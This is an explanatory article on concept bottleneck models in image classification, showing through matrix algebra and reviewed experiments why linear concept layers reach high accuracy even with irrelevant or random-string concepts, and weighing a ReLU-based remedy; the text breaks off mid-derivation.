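# High accuracy from irrelevant concepts in linear concept bottleneck models

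## What a concept bottleneck model is and what its accuracy was taken to show

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input, usually an image, on a list of concepts with ordinary human names, and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The design comes from interpretable machine learning, which tries to build models whose decisions a person can follow. One layer of a CBM consists of these concept scores, so every number in it has a name, unlike the numbers in the layers of an ordinary image classifier, which have no agreed meaning.

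The usual example is bird identification. A birdwatcher who cannot name a species on sight can still note that the wings are black and the belly yellow, and look up that combination. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a model that works similarly and gave the design its name. They used a public collection of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species, with labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels were noisy, so the team gave every bird of a species the majority label for that species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged.

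Such a model has three parts. The backbone is a network, usually pretrained on other images, that turns a photograph into a vector of d numbers, its features. The concept layer maps the features to K concept scores (here K is 112). The head maps the concept scores to one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. A linear concept layer is a matrix, W_c, with K rows and d columns, so each concept score is a weighted sum of features. A linear head is also a matrix, W_f, with a row for each species and a column for each concept. Much of the design's appeal is that anyone can look up in W_f how much "black wing" counts towards "crow".

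Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to the concept scores and f is the head. Task accuracy is how often f(g(x)) gives the right species. Concept accuracy is how often g(x) agrees with the attribute labels. An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a value that a person supplies. For example, if the model scores "red wing" high for a bird with a black wing, the person overwrites the score and the head computes the species again. These are still the usual criteria for evaluating such models. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, lists them as task fidelity, concept fidelity and intervenability. Intervenability means that the task prediction should improve as a person corrects more concepts.

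### Three ways to train one

The two functions g and f can learn separately or together, and the choice turns out to matter. In independent training, g learns to match the human attribute labels and f learns to predict the species from those same human labels. The two meet only at test time, when the head receives predicted scores in place of the true values it learned from. Sequential training starts with the same g but then fits f to the scores that g really produces, so the head can adjust to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

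task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets the price of departing from the attribute labels. As λ shrinks to zero the attribute labels stop mattering and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, the joint model approaches the sequential one.

Koh and colleagues report error rates for the birds, which come to these accuracies:

| Training | Species correct | Attributes correct |
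|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept training | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The attribute figure in the last row comes from a linear probe, a linear classifier that the team trained afterwards to test how well the ordinary network's features predict the attributes. The team says the joint model names species more accurately because it can adjust the concepts in whatever way helps the task.

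Their second test case was grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here, and correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 3. But in a joint model with λ set too low, putting in the correct concept values slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to tell how well interventions will work. For the birds, the heads of the sequential and joint models take unbounded scores rather than a yes or a no, so they set an attribute by moving its score to the 5th or the 95th percentile of its values in training.

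### Frozen backbones and borrowed concepts

All of this depended on attribute labels, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided most of the labelling with the post-hoc CBM, which freezes a pretrained network (the backbone) and adds a concept layer and a head on top. For each concept, they collected 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, often from a different dataset, and fitted a linear classifier to separate them in the backbone's feature space. The concept's direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and an image's score for the concept is the length of its feature vector along that direction, up to scaling. A sparse linear head, one with many weights at zero, then predicts the label from these scores. On the bird dataset, an original CBM needed about twenty times as many annotations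 to reach similar performance.

To avoid the work of collecting even fifty pairs per concept, they offered a version that needs only the concept's name. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model with two networks, one for images and one for text, that produce vectors in the same space. The training task in OpenAI's *CLIP* was to pick out the text that accompanied a given image from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper behind the model, shows the procedure as a grid of products between every image vector and every text vector in a batch, with the true pairs on the diagonal. After training, the score of an image against a text is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is high when they point in similar directions. A photograph of a cardinal therefore gets a score for "red wings" even if nobody has labelled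 its wings. It also gets a score for any other string of characters, because the text network produces a vector for whatever it receives.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concept names from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts (a cat has whiskers, a truck has a bumper). In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead prompted GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed names that were too long, too close to a class name, near-duplicates of one another, or without a strong CLIP response on any training image. They trained a linear W_c on the frozen features of a backbone, which need not be CLIP, so that each concept's scores across the training images rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its name, and dropped concepts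 that matched poorly. Finally, they added a sparse linear head with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

For the birds this gave 211 concepts and a task accuracy of 74.3%, against 76.7% for the unrestricted network. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the model reached 72.0% against 76.1%. No earlier CBM had worked at that scale. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still uses nearly the same prompts, with GPT-4, and much the same filters. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) first extracts recurring directions from CLIP's image features and then has a multimodal language model name them, but its headline result is also a comparison of accuracies, an average of 87.0% over eleven datasets against 87.4% for a linear probe on the same backbone.

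Koh and colleagues could check each concept against human labels. A label-free model usually has no such labels, so its concept accuracy can't be measured, and the remaining evidence is agreement with CLIP, human raters' opinions and task accuracy. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that task accuracy has become the primary measure of success for post-hoc CBMs, and that it hides whether the concepts mean anything.

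### The inference from accuracy to reasoning

The argument for trusting these models is that they predict the label accurately using only the concepts, so the concepts must explain the predictions. If so, a person could learn why the model made a decision by reading the concept scores and the weights.

The first premise seemed safe because it followed from the model's architecture. In the words of Koh and colleagues, the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". The second premise seemed like an achievement because older bottleneck models had been less accurate than ordinary networks, and many people had come to believe that making a model interpretable meant losing accuracy. Accuracy also seemed to depend on the quality of the concepts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues got 52.0% with 170 labelled concepts, compared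 with 70.1% for the original model. They suspected that the list of concepts was too limited for such fine distinctions. Accuracy rose to 60.0% with 527 concepts from ConceptNet and CLIP. That fits their suspicion, but the improvement could also have come from giving the head about three times as many inputs.

The explanations also read well. In the label-free bird model of Oikarinen and colleagues, "a red head" contributed most to one correct prediction of red-headed woodpecker. In their ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" counted towards both orange and lemon, and colour separated the two. For each of 4,505 concept scores, they later paid online raters to judge whether the concept's name fitted the ten highest-scoring images. The raters agreed or strongly agreed 76.4% of the time. This is decent evidence about the top of each concept's range, but little evidence about the middling scores that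 most images receive. The backbone's own neurons, with descriptions generated by a program, got 65.2%, which is closer than one might expect.

The most persuasive result probably came from an older experiment, in which Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background in the training photographs and shuffled the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network, which had learned the backgrounds, misclassified 63% of the birds, while the CBMs misclassified between 48% and 50%. So the concepts changed what the models relied on in that experiment. But those CBMs had learned their concepts from human labels, with a backbone that was free to change, so the result does not necessarily apply to CBMs with a frozen backbone and concept names from GPT-3.

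The weak point of the argument is the word "concepts" in its first premise. The architecture guarantees only that the predicted label depends on K numbers, not that those numbers mean what their names say. Training the head has no effect on whether they do, because the head is fitted to columns of numbers without using their names. If the names of two columns were swapped, so that the scores for "hooked beak" were named "red wing", the explanation would change but every prediction would stay the same.

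### Two kinds of bypass

Leakage is information in a concept's score or representation beyond that concept's value. Bypass means that the model as a whole predicts the label without relying on what the concepts mean. People use "bypass" for two rather different situations.

A side channel is a path to the prediction that bypasses the concept scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues deliberately added one for cases where the concept list is too limited. Their hybrid model has a second linear predictor that works directly on the backbone's features and adds its output to the head's. On CIFAR-100 this brought the accuracy from 52.0% back up to 68.0%. In a variant that *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes, the head receives both the concept scores and the raw features. In both designs the path is visible in the architecture, and in the hybrid model one can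 delete the extra predictor to measure the accuracy from the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues pointed out a drawback for interventions. If a person corrects the "red wing" score, the direct path may still carry the model's original reading of the wing.

The other kind needs no extra path. All the information goes through the concept scores, as in the diagram, but the head uses them as a code for the backbone's features and not as statements about wings and beaks. Each score is one measurement of those features, and several hundred measurements together may determine most of what the backbone extracted from the image, whatever the scores are called. Training a score to predict its concept does not rule this out. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that nothing in the usual training objective stops a concept's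 representation from encoding other things too, and that in the worst case it could encode the entire input. There is no connection to delete here, and we cannot tell from task accuracy whether the head relies on the scores' meanings or on the code.

An appendix to the paper by Oikarinen and colleagues already contained a hint of this. They switched off their filters to see what each one did. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 86.3% with all the filters and 86.6% with none. Without the filters, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" were on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight. They had designed the filters to improve the explanations, not the accuracy, and they took the similar accuracy as a sign that the method was robust to small changes in the concept list.

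In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave CBMs with a linear concept layer and a linear head a vocabulary from Roman law, and then one of random letters, such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud". With either vocabulary, the models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a hundred-class version of ImageNet.

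## How a linear head can undo a linear concept layer

Roman law and random letters do these models so little harm because of a fact about matrices. The concept layer multiplies the feature vector z by W_c to get the concept scores, and the head multiplies those scores by W_f to get the class scores. Written out, the class scores are

W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z.

The product W_f W_c is one matrix, with a row for each class and a column for each feature. The model therefore computes each class score as a weighted sum of the backbone's features, just as a linear probe does. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. They point out that it arises even when the concept layer and the head are trained one after the other, as in label-free models, because the two matrices still multiply into one.

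They also conclude that the concept scores are redundant and that the model's behaviour does not depend on the concept set. This does not follow just from the fact that W_f and W_c multiply into a single matrix, because for a given W_c there may be no W_f that yields the matrix needed to classify well. If W_c had only one row, for example, every class score would be a multiple of the same number. The conclusion therefore depends on which linear classifiers a head can reproduce from a given set of concept scores.

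### Which classifiers a head can reproduce

Suppose a linear probe with weight matrix W classifies the features well, and we want a head W_f such that W_f W_c = W. In the product W_f W_c, the row for a class such as "crow" is the sum of the K rows of W_c, each multiplied by the head's weight from that concept to "crow". Training the head changes these weights but not the rows of W_c. The row space of W_c is the set of all such weighted sums, so a head that reproduces W exists exactly when every row of W lies in that space.

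The size of the row space depends on how many rows are independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. That number is the rank of W_c. If the rank is d, the row space contains every possible vector of d weights, and for every linear classifier on the features there is a head that reproduces it. This takes at least d concepts, but they don't have to be relevant to the task. When a model scores images with CLIP directly, each row of W_c is the text vector for a concept's name, and "yeoxs" supplies a row just as "red wings" does. (CLIP's cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image vector, so z is then the image vector scaled to length one.)

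When W_c is square and invertible, the head W_f = W W_c⁻¹ undoes the concept layer. Multiplying the concept scores by W_c⁻¹ recovers the features, and multiplying by W then classifies them. W_c is usually not square, so the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, W_c⁺, replaces the inverse. Given a list of concept scores, W_c⁺ returns the feature vector that comes closest to producing them, or the shortest such vector if several are equally close.

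Applying W_c to a feature vector z and then W_c⁺ to the result recovers the part of z in the row space of W_c. The rest of z is perpendicular to every row of W_c, so it doesn't affect any concept score and no head can recover it. If the rows of W also lie in the row space of W_c, the missing part doesn't affect the probe's class scores either, and W_f = W W_c⁺ reproduces the probe exactly.

This is a special case of the matrix equation AXB = C, which the mathematician Roger Penrose solved in the 1950s. *Reproductive and non-reproductive solutions of the matrix equation AXB=C* (2011) restates his theorem that solutions exist only under a consistency condition. Here that condition reduces to W W_c⁺ W_c = W, which is the row-space condition in symbols. Penrose also gave a formula for all the solutions, and *A note on solutions of the matrix equation AXB=C* (2013) works out how many free parameters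 it needs. For the head of a CBM the formula becomes

W_f = W W_c⁺ + Y (I − W_c W_c⁺),

where I is the identity matrix and Y is any matrix of the same shape as W_f. If the rows of W_c are independent, the second term is zero and only one head will do. If there are more concepts than the rank r, each class has K − r weights' worth of freedom, and every choice gives the same class scores on every image.

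In practice the head learns by minimising its classification error on the training images, not by computing a pseudoinverse. When W_c has rank d, a head on the concept scores and a probe on the features can produce the same class scores, so their lowest training loss is the same. The usual loss for a linear head also has no suboptimal local minima. Ordinary training therefore approaches the probe's performance without being given W.

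Many CBMs standardise the concept scores before the head receives them. For instance, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, a paper that trains concept layers on labels from an object detector, subtract each concept's training mean and divide by its standard deviation. Write μ for the vector of means and D for the diagonal matrix of standard deviations. The standardised scores are D⁻¹(W_c z − μ). A head with weights W_f D and an added constant W_f μ then gives

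W_f D D⁻¹ (W_c z − μ) + W_f μ = W_f W_c z,

which is the same as before. Standardising therefore has no effect on which classifiers a head can reproduce, though it does affect how large the weights have to be.

### A worked example with two features

Let the backbone have two features, z1 and z2, and suppose that a good score for some class is 3z1 + z2.

To compute the class score 3z1 + z2 from the concept scores z1 + z2 and z1 − z2, the head needs weights of 2 and 1, because 2(z1 + z2) + (z1 − z2) = 3z1 + z2. For example, an image with z1 = 2 and z2 = 1 has concept scores of 3 and 1, so the head gives it a class score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, which equals 3 × 2 + 1.

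If the concepts are instead 2z1 + z2 and z1 + z2, the weights become 2 and −1. The same image has concept scores of 5 and 3, which again give 2 × 5 − 3 = 7.

The concept z1 + z2 is in both sets and gives any image the same score in each, but its weight is 2 in one model and −1 in the other. A person reading the weights would conclude that the concept counts for the class in one model and against it in the other, although the two models give every image the same class score. The same thing happens in ordinary regression, where a variable's coefficient depends on which other variables are in the equation. It is awkward for CBMs because the weights are supposed to be the explanation.

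With only one concept, the head generally can't reproduce the class score exactly. Suppose that z1 and z2 are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, and that the only concept is z1 + z2. A head with weight a is off by (3 − a)z1 + (1 − a)z2, so its mean squared error is (3 − a)² + (1 − a)². The best weight is 2, which leaves an error of 2. The variance of 3z1 + z2 is 9 + 1 = 10, so one concept that was not designed for the task accounts for 80% of the variation in the class score. Other concepts do better or worse:

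| Concepts | Best weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 | 2 and 1 | 0 |
| 2z1 + z2 and z1 + z2 | 2 and −1 | 0 |
| 2z1 + z2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| z1 + z2 | 2 | 2 |
| z1 − z2 | 1 | 8 |

These errors depend on the features being uncorrelated. If z1 and z2 have a correlation of 0.9, the best weight for z1 + z2 alone is still 2, but the error falls to 0.2, while the variance of the class score rises to 15.4. The head still has no access to z1 − z2, but this difference now barely varies from image to image. So the head can come very close to the class score even when the row-space condition fails, provided that the features hardly vary in the directions that the concepts don't capture.

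### Concept layers drawn at random

Srivastava and colleagues set out to explain why large sets of randomly selected concepts had come close to carefully chosen ones in earlier experiments. They analysed a concept layer that has learned nothing at all, in which every entry of W_c is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Their Theorem 4.1 takes any linear score on the features, w·z + b, and compares it with the best linear score on the K random concept scores. E(K) is the mean squared difference between the two, averaged over images and over draws of W_c. If the features vary in all d directions, then

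E(K) ≤ λ_max (1 − K/d) ‖w‖² when K is less than d, and

E(K) = 0 when K is d or more.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights in w, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is their variance along the direction in which they vary most. With several classes, the theorem applies to each class score separately, and the total error is the sum of the errors for each class.

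When there are d or more concepts, the first d random rows of W_c are linearly independent with probability 1. W_c then has rank d, which satisfies the rank condition, and its pseudoinverse gives a perfect head.

For fewer concepts, the proof starts from a single draw of W_c. Any head on the concept scores is equivalent to a vector of feature weights v in the row space of W_c. The difference between the two scores is (w − v)·z, plus a constant that the head's bias can cancel. The variance of this difference is at most λ_max times the squared length of w − v. Choosing v as the point of the row space closest to w therefore limits the error to at most λ_max times the squared distance from w to the row space.

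It remains to find how far w is, on average, from a random K-dimensional subspace. A standard normal distribution has no preferred direction, so the subspace is equally likely to have any orientation. One may therefore keep the subspace fixed, as the first K coordinate axes, and give w a random direction. The d squared coordinates of w always add up to ‖w‖², and by symmetry they all have the same average, ‖w‖²/d. The squared distance to the subspace is the sum of the d − K squared coordinates outside it, which averages (1 − K/d)‖w‖². (In the paper's appendix λ_max appears squared, because there it stands for an eigenvalue of the square root of the covariance matrix. The quantity is the same.)

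In the two-feature example with uncorrelated features, λ_max is 1 and ‖w‖² is 10, so the bound for a single random concept is 1 × (1 − 1/2) × 10 = 5. The concept z1 + z2 left an error of 2 because it points in nearly the same direction as 3z1 + z2. The perpendicular concept z1 − z2 left an error of 8. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane leave errors that add up to 10, so the average over all directions is exactly 5.

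The bound is tight here only because the features vary equally in every direction. When they don't, it can be far above the actual error, because it uses the largest variance for every direction. With a correlation of 0.9, λ_max is 1.9 and the bound is 9.5, but the average error for one random concept is about 3.0. An error in the class scores also may not change the label, which depends only on which score is highest. Accuracy can therefore come close to that of a linear probe well before K reaches d.

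The text vectors for a real vocabulary are not normal draws. They may cluster in some directions and barely cover others, in which case the formula for K below d does not apply. The exact result for rank d requires only d linearly independent rows, which need not be random.

### Features that occupy fewer dimensions

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer than d concepts may be enough. Srivastava and colleagues' theorem assumes that the features vary in all d directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead start from the manifold hypothesis, that a network's feature vectors lie on or near a surface with m dimensions, where m is much smaller than d. They cite empirical support for this hypothesis but note that it may fail in some settings.

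In the simplest case the surface is flat, a linear subspace. Every feature vector then has the form z = Ut, where t is a list of m coordinates and U is a fixed matrix with m perpendicular columns of length one. The concept scores are W_c U t. The matrix W_c U has K rows and only m columns. If W_c is random and K is at least m, this matrix has rank m with probability 1, and its pseudoinverse recovers t from the scores. Multiplying t by U gives back the features, and multiplying those by the probe's weights W gives the class scores. All of this fits into one linear head:

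W_f = W U (W_c U)⁺.

The reconstruction is exact for every image. It also works for a non-random concept layer, as long as no direction in the subspace is perpendicular to all the concept rows. If a backbone's features lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, 100 irrelevant concepts could be enough to recover all 2,048 features. The correlated example above is an approximate case, with m close to 1.

The result also allows an invertible non-linear function after the concept layer, such as tanh, which maps every number into the range between −1 and 1. It turns a score of 1 into about 0.76 and a score of 2 into about 0.96. No two scores give the same output, so a head can apply the inverse function to recover the original scores and then continue as before. A linear head can't do this, except roughly for scores near zero, where tanh is nearly a straight line. This part of the result therefore applies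 to more flexible heads, such as a small neural network, and even these would be limited by rounding. The tanh of 10 differs from 1 by only about four parts in a billion, so it rounds to 1 when stored as an ordinary 32-bit number.

A real feature surface is probably curved. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional because one number gives a position on it, but it needs a plane to lie in. A single linear score, such as horizontal position, can't distinguish the top from the bottom. So K ≥ m is not generally enough for curved surfaces, and the argument for them is based on the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma.

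In its original form, the lemma concerns a finite set of points in a high-dimensional space. If K is large enough, a suitably scaled random linear map into K dimensions very probably preserves all the distances between the points to within a small percentage. The required K grows with the logarithm of the number of points and does not depend on d. In a CBM, this means that the concept scores of two images are about as far apart as their features. If crows and cardinals formed separate clusters among the features, they will still form separate clusters among scores for random strings.

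Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, used the lemma when they built artificial data to test a measure of leakage. They generated concept scores by random projection, to imitate the opaque way a CBM produces them, and cited the lemma to explain why the data points keep their relative positions. They also noted that random projections of b features into more than b concepts still span only b dimensions.

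Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the link from a finite set of images to a whole curved surface, using a theorem that Baraniuk and Wakin proved in 2009. The number of random concepts that it requires is of the order of

m × log(dVR / τε) × log(1/p) / ε².

Here ε is the permitted relative error in the distances and p is the probability of failure. V is the volume of the surface, 1/τ limits how sharply it bends, and R describes how evenly a set of points can cover it. The requirement is proportional to m but grows only logarithmically with d. If the distances stay within this error, a sufficiently flexible head can recover the features or something equivalent to them.

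These results make high accuracy from random concepts unsurprising, but they don't give a useful estimate of how many concepts are needed. The formula for surfaces leaves out a constant factor. A standard version of the original lemma includes the constants, and for 10,000 images it requires about 7,900 random concepts to keep every squared distance to within 10%. But a backbone with 2,048 features would allow exact recovery from 2,048 independent concepts. The lemma also doesn't provide a linear head. For linear CBMs the rank conditions are probably the better explanation, and the lemma is more relevant to flexible heads.

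A flexible head can sometimes learn a lot about the label from one concept score. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) had already explained leakage geometrically, as a projection of the data onto the subspace spanned by the concept layer's weights. In one of their examples, the data form four clusters in a plane, and only the two upper clusters have the concept. Knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the label, because each label has one cluster above and one below. But from bottom to top, the clusters are at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, so a score that rises with height still separates all four.

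The head classified each point by its three nearest neighbours among the concept scores. It predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy, where knowing the concept alone would give 50%. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to 49.5%. In another example, no point had the concept, but the label could still be predicted from the scores with 98.1% accuracy. A linear head on a single score cannot separate labels that alternate as the score increases, so with one concept this effect is stronger than the matrix product can produce.

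### What limits the mechanism

The most obvious limit is the number of concepts. The rank of W_c cannot exceed K, so a model with fewer concepts than feature dimensions cannot represent some linear classifiers of the features. The label-free bird model of Oikarinen and colleagues had 211 concepts on a backbone with 512 features, so its concept scores cannot determine an arbitrary feature vector. But that backbone had already learned to classify the 200 species, so its features may well vary mainly along the directions that separate them, and the concept scores may lose much less information than one would expect from the two numbers.

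A long vocabulary does not guarantee a high rank either. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 features of their backbone. However, they trained the concept layer to match the scores of a separate vision-language model, and each score is a weighted sum of that model's image features. If a linear layer fits these scores by least squares, its rank cannot exceed the number of those image features, however many strings there are.

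Rows can also be independent but nearly parallel. Suppose the concepts in the two-feature example were z1 + z2 and z1 + 1.01z2. The row-space condition still holds, but the weights for 3z1 + z2 are now 203 and −200. These large weights amplify the small difference between two nearly identical scores. Independent random errors of about 0.01 in each concept score would typically change the class score by about 2.85, compared with about 0.02 for the concepts z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. A vocabulary with many near-synonyms, such as "cars", "car" and "a car", could have this problem, so rank alone is not enough to judge a concept layer.

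Penalties on the head's weights make such solutions expensive. Srivastava and colleagues add a penalty called the elastic net to the classification loss. For a head W_f it is

λ [ (1 − α) ½ ‖W_f‖₂² + α ‖W_f‖₁ ],

where ‖W_f‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights, ‖W_f‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and λ and α set the strength of the penalty and the balance between its two parts. Tapli and colleagues use a similar one. The squared part discourages large weights such as 203 and −200. The absolute part sets many weights to exactly zero, which gives a sparse head. The solution W W_c⁺ for a random concept layer usually has no zeros at all, because it takes a little from every concept. A sparse head has to make each class score from a few rows of W_c, which is a much stricter condition than lying somewhere in the row space.

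Standardisation matters here, even though it made no difference before. Without it, multiplying all the concept scores by 100 would let the head produce the same class scores with weights 100 times smaller, and so with a much lower penalty. Standardisation prevents this by fixing each concept's standard deviation at 1.

### Concept layers that learn from the labels

So far, W_c has been fixed while the head is trained, as in post-hoc CBMs, label-free CBMs and sequential training. In independent training, the head is not trained on predicted scores, so its weights cannot adapt to a particular W_c and the mechanism does not apply.

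In joint training, the concept layer also learns from the task, so far fewer concepts are enough. With two classes, the label depends only on the difference between the two class scores, which is a single weighted sum of features. One concept is therefore enough if its row of W_c can learn those weights. With C classes, adding the same number to every class score changes neither the label nor the predicted probabilities. One class score can therefore be subtracted from all of them, which sets it to zero and leaves C − 1 differences. A concept layer with C − 1 suitable rows can carry everything that a linear probe would use. That is nine concepts for ten classes and 199 for the 200 bird species, even if the backbone has thousands of features.

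A fixed random concept layer would generally need as many concepts as the features have dimensions to match a linear probe, because its rows don't favour the directions that separate the classes. A layer trained on the labels can align all its rows with those directions. In joint training the concept loss counteracts this, but its effect weakens as its weight shrinks. A CBM with fewer concepts than feature dimensions can therefore still classify as well as a linear probe, so a low K is a safeguard against high accuracy from irrelevant concepts only if the concept layer can't adapt to the task.

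### What the head still depends on

The head of a linear CBM depends only on the concept scores, so it can be misleading to say, as Tapli and colleagues do, that the model bypasses the bottleneck entirely. But the algebra removes the reason to think that the head's weights reflect what the concept names mean.

The effect of an intervention on one concept depends on the other concepts in the layer. In the two-feature example, raising the score for z1 + z2 by 1 raises the class score by 2 if the other concept is z1 − z2, but lowers it by 1 if the other concept is 2z1 + z2. With three concepts, z1 + z2, z1 − z2 and z1, the weights are no longer unique. The weights 2, 1 and 0 give the class score 3z1 + z2, but so do 1, 0 and 2, and so do 1.5, 0.5 and 1, which is the pseudoinverse solution. These three heads give the same class score for every image, so they have the same task accuracy. But if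 a person corrects the score for z1 + z2 by raising it by 1 and leaves the other two alone, the class score rises by 2, 1 or 1.5, depending on which head training found.

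## The view that linear layers cause the bypass and a non-linear layer prevents it

If a linear head can undo a linear concept layer, an obvious remedy is to make part of the model non-linear. Tapli and colleagues argue that a single non-linear function is enough to stop the concept layer and the head from collapsing into one linear classifier.

The diagnosis has considerable merit. The collapse follows from the architecture, so a better concept list or more training images would not fix it. It affects some of the best-known recent designs, including post-hoc and label-free CBMs. The remedy is also easy to test by adding or removing the non-linear function and leaving everything else unchanged. Tapli and colleagues suspect that designers went back to linear layers for simplicity, or because they assumed that the features of vision-language models were already meaningful. They recommend that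 anyone evaluating a CBM routinely compare relevant with irrelevant concepts, which is good advice even if the remedy does not work as they describe.

### The experiment with random strings

Tapli and colleagues replaced the linear concept layer with a small network called the concept encoder, which has two linear layers with a ReLU between them. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For comparison, they also built a linear version without the ReLU.

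The backbone of both versions was a frozen ResNet-50, a common image network with 2,048 features. The encoder first learned to reproduce the scores that SAIL, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, gave each image for each concept. A linear head then learned to predict the label from the encoder's scores.

The vocabulary was either the GPT-3 concepts from the label-free CBM or 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters. The team trained each model ten times from different random starting weights on ImageNet100 (100 of ImageNet's classes) and on Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene).

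The choice of vocabulary made almost no difference to the linear CBMs' accuracy. The ReLU CBMs lost roughly 25 percentage points on ImageNet100 when the strings replaced the GPT-3 concepts, and they did much worse on Places365 too. Their accuracy varied more from run to run with the strings.

This is good evidence that adding the ReLU made accuracy depend on the concept set, but weaker evidence that the ReLU prevents a bypass. According to the supplement by Tapli and colleagues, the ReLU CBM in this comparison is the same model that scored 85.47% with GPT-3 concepts in another experiment. Losing 25 points with random strings leaves it at about 60%, whereas guessing among a hundred classes would give 1%. So the model still classified most images correctly from scores for strings such as "gsankm" and "qkfns", which have no meaning it could have relied on.

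The two vocabularies also differed in size. The GPT-3 list for ImageNet100 had 4,751 concepts, nearly twice the number of random strings. This difference probably doesn't account for the whole 25-point gap, but a comparison with 2,500 concepts on each side would have been cleaner. The team tested the Roman law vocabulary with linear CBMs but did not report results for the ReLU version, so we don't know how well real but irrelevant words would have done there.

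### What the ReLU costs, and how distillation recovers some of it

The ReLU lowers accuracy even when the concepts are relevant. Tapli and colleagues measured its effect on ImageNet100 with and without distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another:

| Encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| With ReLU | 82.27% | 85.56% |

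A linear probe on the same ResNet-50 features scored 91.30%. Adding the ReLU lowered accuracy by 5.7 points without distillation and 4.8 points with it, although the main text gives 85.47% for the distilled ReLU model.

On Places365 the probe scored 47.33%, the ReLU CBM 33.64% and the distilled ReLU CBM 35.44%. Distillation recovered about a third of the gap between the ReLU CBM and the probe on ImageNet100 and about an eighth on Places365, so the team's claim that distillation closes the gap is generous.

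The teacher in this distillation is the linear probe itself. While the head learns the labels, an extra term in its loss pulls its class scores towards those that the probe gives the same image. If the probe's weight matrix is W and the encoder's concept scores are c, the extra term rewards the head for making

W_f c ≈ W z.

For a linear concept layer, c is W_c z, so the extra term trains the head to make W_f W_c equal to W, which is the equation for a complete bypass. In the ReLU model the two sides may not match exactly, but the term still trains the head to reproduce a classifier without concepts. It seems odd to add a ReLU so that the model can't act as a linear probe and then train it to imitate one.

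Tapli and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for future work on leakage, to find out whether distilled models encode label information outside the declared concepts. The same risk applies to the random-string experiment, because its ReLU CBM was distilled. Without distillation, the model's accuracy with random strings might have been below 60%, which would have been stronger evidence that the ReLU prevents the bypass.

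The lists of top concepts don't settle the question either. For randomly chosen classes, the team shows the five concepts that contributed most to the prediction. "A bright orange breast" comes first for the robin, and "pasta" for carbonara. The list for the slide rule starts with "rulers" but also includes "a height chart" and "a train schedule". These probably look like a slide rule to an image network because they all have rows of small figures, but nobody would use them to explain what a slide rule is.

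How much accuracy the ReLU model loses relative to the probe depends heavily on which vision-language model supplies the target scores. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, replacing SAIL with SigLIP, a similar model from Google, raised the distilled ReLU CBM from 85.56% to 90.12%, only 1.2 points below the probe. With a stronger backbone and SigLIP, it reached 96.14%, compared with 96.56% for the probe. SAIL gave the lowest accuracy of the four vision-language models with every backbone, and the random-string comparison used only SAIL. It would be useful to know whether random strings also lower accuracy by 25 points with SigLIP. If they lower it by only two or three, there would be little reason to prefer the ReLU.

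### The last matrix and the head still multiply into one

The paper by Tapli and colleagues gives two positions for the ReLU. The abstract, both in the paper and on the conference website, places the non-linear layer "between concept activations and the classifier". The method section puts the ReLU inside the concept encoder, before the concept scores. The experiments used the encoder described in the method section.

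Write A and B for the encoder's two matrices, and a and b for the constants (biases) that such layers normally add. The encoder first computes a list of hidden units,

h = ReLU(Az + a),

and then the concept scores,

c = Bh + b.

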